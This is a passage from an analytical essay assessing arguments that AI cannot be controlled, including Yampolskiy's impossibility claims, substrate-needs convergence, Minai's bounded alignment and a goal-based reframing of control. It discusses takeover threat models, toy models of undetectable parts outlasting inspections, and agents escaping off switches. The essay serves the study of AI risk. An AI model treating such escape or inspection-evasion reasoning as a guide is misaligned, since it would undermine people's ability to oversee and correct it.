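Yampolskiy concludes that people can't have both safety and control with 100 per cent certainty, which is a narrower claim than that they can't control AI. Yampolskiy allows that they could give up some capability for some control, and that the resulting system could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk. Haider also sets a high standard, defining complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. But a system can be safe without being predictable, such as a machine that rolls dice inside a locked box.

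Yampolskiy replies that partial safety doesn't exist where extinction is possible. Small risks do add up, so keeping the total risk over a century below 1 per cent requires a risk of about 1 in 10,000 or less each year. But if people keep reducing the yearly risk, the total need not approach certainty. For example, a risk that starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every year stays below 2 per cent in total, however long it lasts. The theorems Yampolskiy cites don't determine whether the real risk would shrink this fast, or at all.

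Choosing the hardest case also limits the argument. A method that could control a self-improving superintelligence would probably work on weaker systems too, but a proof that no such method exists would not show that weaker systems are uncontrollable. Yampolskiy leaves the easier cases for future work and expects technology to force people to face the hardest case eventually, which is a prediction about what people will build.

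Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, notes that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might invent, so a single safe design would refute it. Yudkowsky also distinguishes a mathematical proof of impossibility from the statement "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof, but apart from the "Disobey!" paradox, most of his argument supports only the weaker statement.

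Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argue that people can choose an AI's goals because they design it, and that greater intelligence is no threat if the AI only tries to help people achieve their own goals. Nobody would then have to regulate it at every step. Yampolskiy objects that such optimists offer opinions instead of proofs. One of them, Baumann, puts the chance of successful alignment at 80 per cent without showing how he derived the figure. The objection is fair, but the lack of a proof that AI can be controlled doesn't establish that control is impossible.

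### Evolution inside the machine

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen argue that shared goals would not be enough. According to their theory of substrate needs convergence, a self-sustaining AI would gradually evolve to serve the physical needs of its own hardware, and in doing so would make the Earth uninhabitable. Remmelt Ellen, in *Limits to Control*, a page last updated in July 2025, gives these definitions:

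- Control: one system influences another so that it reaches the states the first system wants.
- Fully autonomous AI: a collection of artificial parts that keeps learning from its environment and maintains itself without people or other living things.
- Safety: the AI's operations keep surrounding conditions within the range that people need to survive.
- Long term: for ever in theory, and hundreds of years in practice.

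An economy of machines that ran its own mines, factories and power stations would be fully autonomous in this sense. No current language model is, because people still make its chips and run the power stations that supply it.

Will Petillo summarised the argument, with Ellen's help, in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*. It has eight premises:

1. No system can sense, model and influence everything around it. Theorems about limited information support this, as does experience with chaotic systems.
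2. Machines that repair, upgrade or copy themselves cause effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee. Observations of complex technology support this.
3. Because of these effects, some parts will act to grow or spread more than the AI intended. This is a conjecture. Petillo compares such parts to cancer cells that escape the immune system.
4. Natural selection favours those parts. This follows from well-tested evolutionary theory, as long as parts pass on their differences when they are copied.
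5. Holding back this selection takes more control than any system can have. This is a conjecture.
6. Parts that serve their own needs therefore gradually replace the others. This follows if the earlier premises are true.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible conditions. Observation supports part of this, since people couldn't survive the heat and chemicals that chip-making requires. That machines would have to spread such conditions over the whole planet is a conjecture.
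8. Self-sustaining machines would outcompete living things. This is a conjecture.

According to Petillo's summary, the AI would eventually destroy all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from AGI is not to build it.

The fifth premise is that the control available is always less than the control required. Ellen argues that a controller can correct only the effects it can detect, model and evaluate, while selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part survive or spread, including the ones the controller misses.

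Selection acts on more effects than any controller can track, but the inequality doesn't follow from this. A thermostat works while ignoring nearly everything that happens in the air of a room. Control depends on whether the effects that a controller misses grow or fade. Petillo illustrates the two possibilities with a gas, in which the random motions of the atoms average out, and with three bodies orbiting one another, whose paths become unpredictable because small errors grow. Counting the effects of a machine economy can't show which of these it would resemble.

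In a simple model, an imperfect inspection can still eliminate unwanted parts if it removes them faster than they multiply. Suppose they double in number every month and an inspection then removes 90 per cent of them. Each month leaves a fifth as many as before, so they die out. If one new unwanted part appears after each inspection, their number settles at about 1.25.

The outcome changes if some parts are harder to detect and their copies inherit this trait. A part that the inspection always misses multiplies to more than a million copies in 20 months. The inspection helps such parts by removing their competitors, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. In this model, the fifth premise holds if parts that the inspection misses arise and the inspectors don't find a new way to detect them in time.

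### Objections and replies

In some toy worlds, undetectable parts almost never arise. For example, suppose a part's behaviour depends only on a stored program, which the part checks against a 256-bit digital fingerprint before running. The chance that a random error passes the check is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so selection has almost no variation to act on.

In the discussion below Petillo's summary, Ellen accepts that error correction works very well for individual bits, and that backups work well in aircraft, whose software isn't constantly changing. Ellen doubts that either would work in a machine economy where software keeps learning and hardware keeps changing. An exact copy of a program can behave differently in new surroundings. These points are a good reason to doubt that the toy world resembles a real machine economy, but they don't prove that every learning system must lose control. An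 AI might be able to keep learning while a fixed core limits what can change.

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) presents a different toy world, an economic model of a superintelligence that wants to make paper clips. To gain more resources, it would need a more powerful AI, but it might lose control of that AI just as people might lose control of it. So under a wide range of conditions in the model, it chooses to restrain itself. This counts against the claim that every superintelligence will expand as far as it can. It is weaker evidence against Landry and Ellen's argument, which concerns selection that nobody chooses.

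Another critic notes that people run many complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that greater intelligence should make this easier. Landry replies with the example of a Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, although both the company and the regulator had safety procedures. Landry argues that control fails where nobody thought to look, and that every model of the world leaves something out. The example shows that failures get past careful controllers, but not that they must accumulate. The aircraft landed safely, and the regulator grounded similar ones until they passed inspection, but nobody could make such a correction after a failure that killed everyone.

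A third objection is that an AI that cared about people would foresee the danger and shut itself down. Landry answers that the AI may never have been aligned, or may prefer to pursue other goals. Such a shutdown would contradict the claim that the AI's initial values make no difference, but not the main theory, which covers only machine systems that persist.

Critics have also asked how long the process would take. Petillo says the argument doesn't depend on infinite time, and Ellen's definition of the long term suggests centuries. But neither gives a rate at which unwanted parts would arise, spread or escape detection, so nobody can calculate from the argument how long it would take.

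### How far the argument has been formalised

Ellen agrees with commenters that the fifth premise is the crux. Petillo's summary leaves out the proof and presents the argument only as plausible. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, Ellen replied that people first need to spend time understanding the premises, and pointed out that Gödel's theorems also relied on unfamiliar methods. A correct proof may well be hard to explain, but the premise remains a conjecture until other researchers can check one.

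*Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, acknowledged that nobody had yet proved the claim in mathematical notation. Landry had worked out the reasoning in computer programs and a specialised analytical language that other researchers couldn't easily follow. To make it easier to explain, Landry reduced it to a simple model over five conversations with the researcher Anders Sandberg. Sandberg's overview of the model represents the AI and its controller as functions that turn strings of bits into other strings. "Hashiness" measures how thoroughly a function mixes information, and the question is whether a controller can keep the output of a complex, hashy function acceptable.

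Suppose the AI turns each input into 256 scrambled bits, and the controller can choose only the input. If an output is acceptable whenever its first bit is 0, the controller needs two tries on average to find a suitable input. If the first 40 bits must all be 0, it needs about a trillion tries. But if the controller can change the output directly, the scrambling doesn't matter. A theorem about such a model would therefore depend on which outputs are acceptable and where the controller can intervene, as well as on how complex the AI is.

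Yampolskiy, Sandberg and Landry were all on the programme of Horizon Omega's *Limits to Control Workshop*, held at the University of Louisville from 11 to 13 June 2025. The organisers said that whether people can keep enough control over AI is a hypothesis that needs serious investigation. In his talk on theoretical limits to control, Sandberg asked, "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The reading list included a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron. In July, Ellen still described impossibility theorems as something the field aims to discover and verify.

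### General intelligence and obedience

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that building a powerful AGI is inconsistent with near-total human control "even in principle". The argument doesn't depend on evolution:

1. To be useful in the real world, a general-purpose agent needs autonomy, creativity, motivation of its own and the ability to keep learning. This is a conjecture that Minai supports with examples.
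2. The same qualities enable it to deceive, disobey and do harm. Observations of people and animals support this.
3. Nobody can anticipate every situation the agent will meet, or how it will behave. Experience with complex systems supports this.
4. What the agent learns may change the values it started with. This happens in people, but whether training could prevent it in an AI is an open question.

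These premises show that an agent able to do all this could also do harm, so its safety can't depend on an inability to do harm. But it doesn't follow that the agent will do harm. A surgeon, for example, has the skill to kill a patient, so patients rely on the surgeon's intentions and the hospital's rules.

Minai's definitions also settle part of the question in advance. An autonomous agent is by definition beyond total human control, and general intelligence is the ability to exploit an environment on the agent's own behalf. A system that did any job its users asked for but had no goals of its own wouldn't be generally intelligent in this sense, though it might be what developers want.

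Minai thinks such a system would be worse than useless, because even a robot waiter would need all 13 qualities on a list of performance attributes. One of these is the ability to do things that people can't do, but human waiters do the job without it. A restaurant could give a robot a fixed menu and a few set routes between the tables, and have it call staff when something unexpected happens. This robot would be less useful than a human waiter, but easier to control.

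Minai proposes bounded alignment instead of complete control. An agent's behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what people expect of one another and of trained animals. Whether this would be safe enough depends on how many agents there are and how much harm each can do. Minai expects millions or billions of agents. If a billion agents each made 100 decisions a day and only one decision in a million was unacceptable, they would make 100,000 unacceptable decisions a day. Most might be no worse than a rude reply, but one could be disastrous if the agent had enough power. Bounded alignment therefore needs to limit how much harm an agent can do as well as how often it misbehaves.

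Minai suggests making agents more like animals, so that people can understand their motives, and teaching them values in stages from the start of training, as parents teach children. Agents could also have permanent built-in features that limit or expose misbehaviour before it becomes dangerous. Minai concedes that even deeply learned values might fail under stress, and dismisses off switches as futile because the agents would roam the physical world and the internet. But people would have to release them first, and an operator who keeps an agent in a data centre can still cut its power.

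### Control as reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, defines control by what people can achieve, whether or not machines obey them. Someone is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably reach them. A lottery winner was not in control of winning, because they couldn't do it reliably. The goals must also require action, so nobody controls the sunrise, which happens anyway.

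Being in control in this sense takes more than power over other things. Chin and colleagues give the example of a farmer who can't cook and so goes hungry despite a great harvest. They list four requirements for being in control. People must be able to set and revise goals. People also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, as Ashby's law requires. The fourth requirement is that the goals of everyone and everything involved fit together well enough.

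This definition removes the "Disobey!" paradox, because nobody can attain a goal that contradicts itself. It also allows delegation. A delivery company that sets the routes and schedules but lets its drivers decide when to brake is in control if the parcels reliably arrive on time. The passenger in Yampolskiy's car that drives to the gym still isn't in control, because the passenger didn't choose the destination.

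The two ways of judging control can give opposite answers:

| Situation | Do people command the AI? | Do people reach the goals they set? |
|---|---|---|
| Software chooses delivery routes and the parcels arrive on time | Only in outline | Yes |
| Programs obey their users, who flood the courts with fake evidence | Yes | No |
| A rogue program attacks a power company, but backups keep the lights on | No | Yes |
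| A car takes its passenger to a gym without asking | No | No |

In the second case, people lose control although no AI gains it. The courts aim to reach sound verdicts but have too little capacity to check the evidence. Chin and colleagues therefore argue that AI far short of superintelligence can cause a loss of control, and that such losses already occur. More time and better ways to check evidence would help the courts, even though neither would give anyone more power over the AI.

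The third case bears on an argument Yampolskiy quotes to show that nobody can control every AI. Even if developers proved one program safe, someone could copy it, remove its safeguards and distribute the altered version so widely that no one could recall it. This is plausible, but people can protect what they care about without controlling every program. For example, banks stay open even though criminals write malicious software. Whether people could stay in control would depend on how much damage the unsafe copies could do and how well everyone else could resist it.

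Chin and colleagues let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on the people who set the goal. This flexibility is useful, but it could hide a gradual loss of control. If AI made it harder to hold fair elections, and people stopped treating them as an attainable goal, they might still appear to be in control of their remaining goals. Chin and colleagues therefore also count it as a loss of control when people give up goals too easily or replace productive goals with unproductive ones. An observer would still have to judge whether people had been realistic or had given up a goal they could have kept.

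A broader definition of control doesn't make a hostile AI less dangerous. If such an AI could defeat every attempt to produce food or keep people alive, people would lose control under any of these definitions. A broader definition also doesn't counter Landry and Ellen's argument, because they count an AI as safe if people merely survive. If their inequality is true, people will eventually be unable to do even that.
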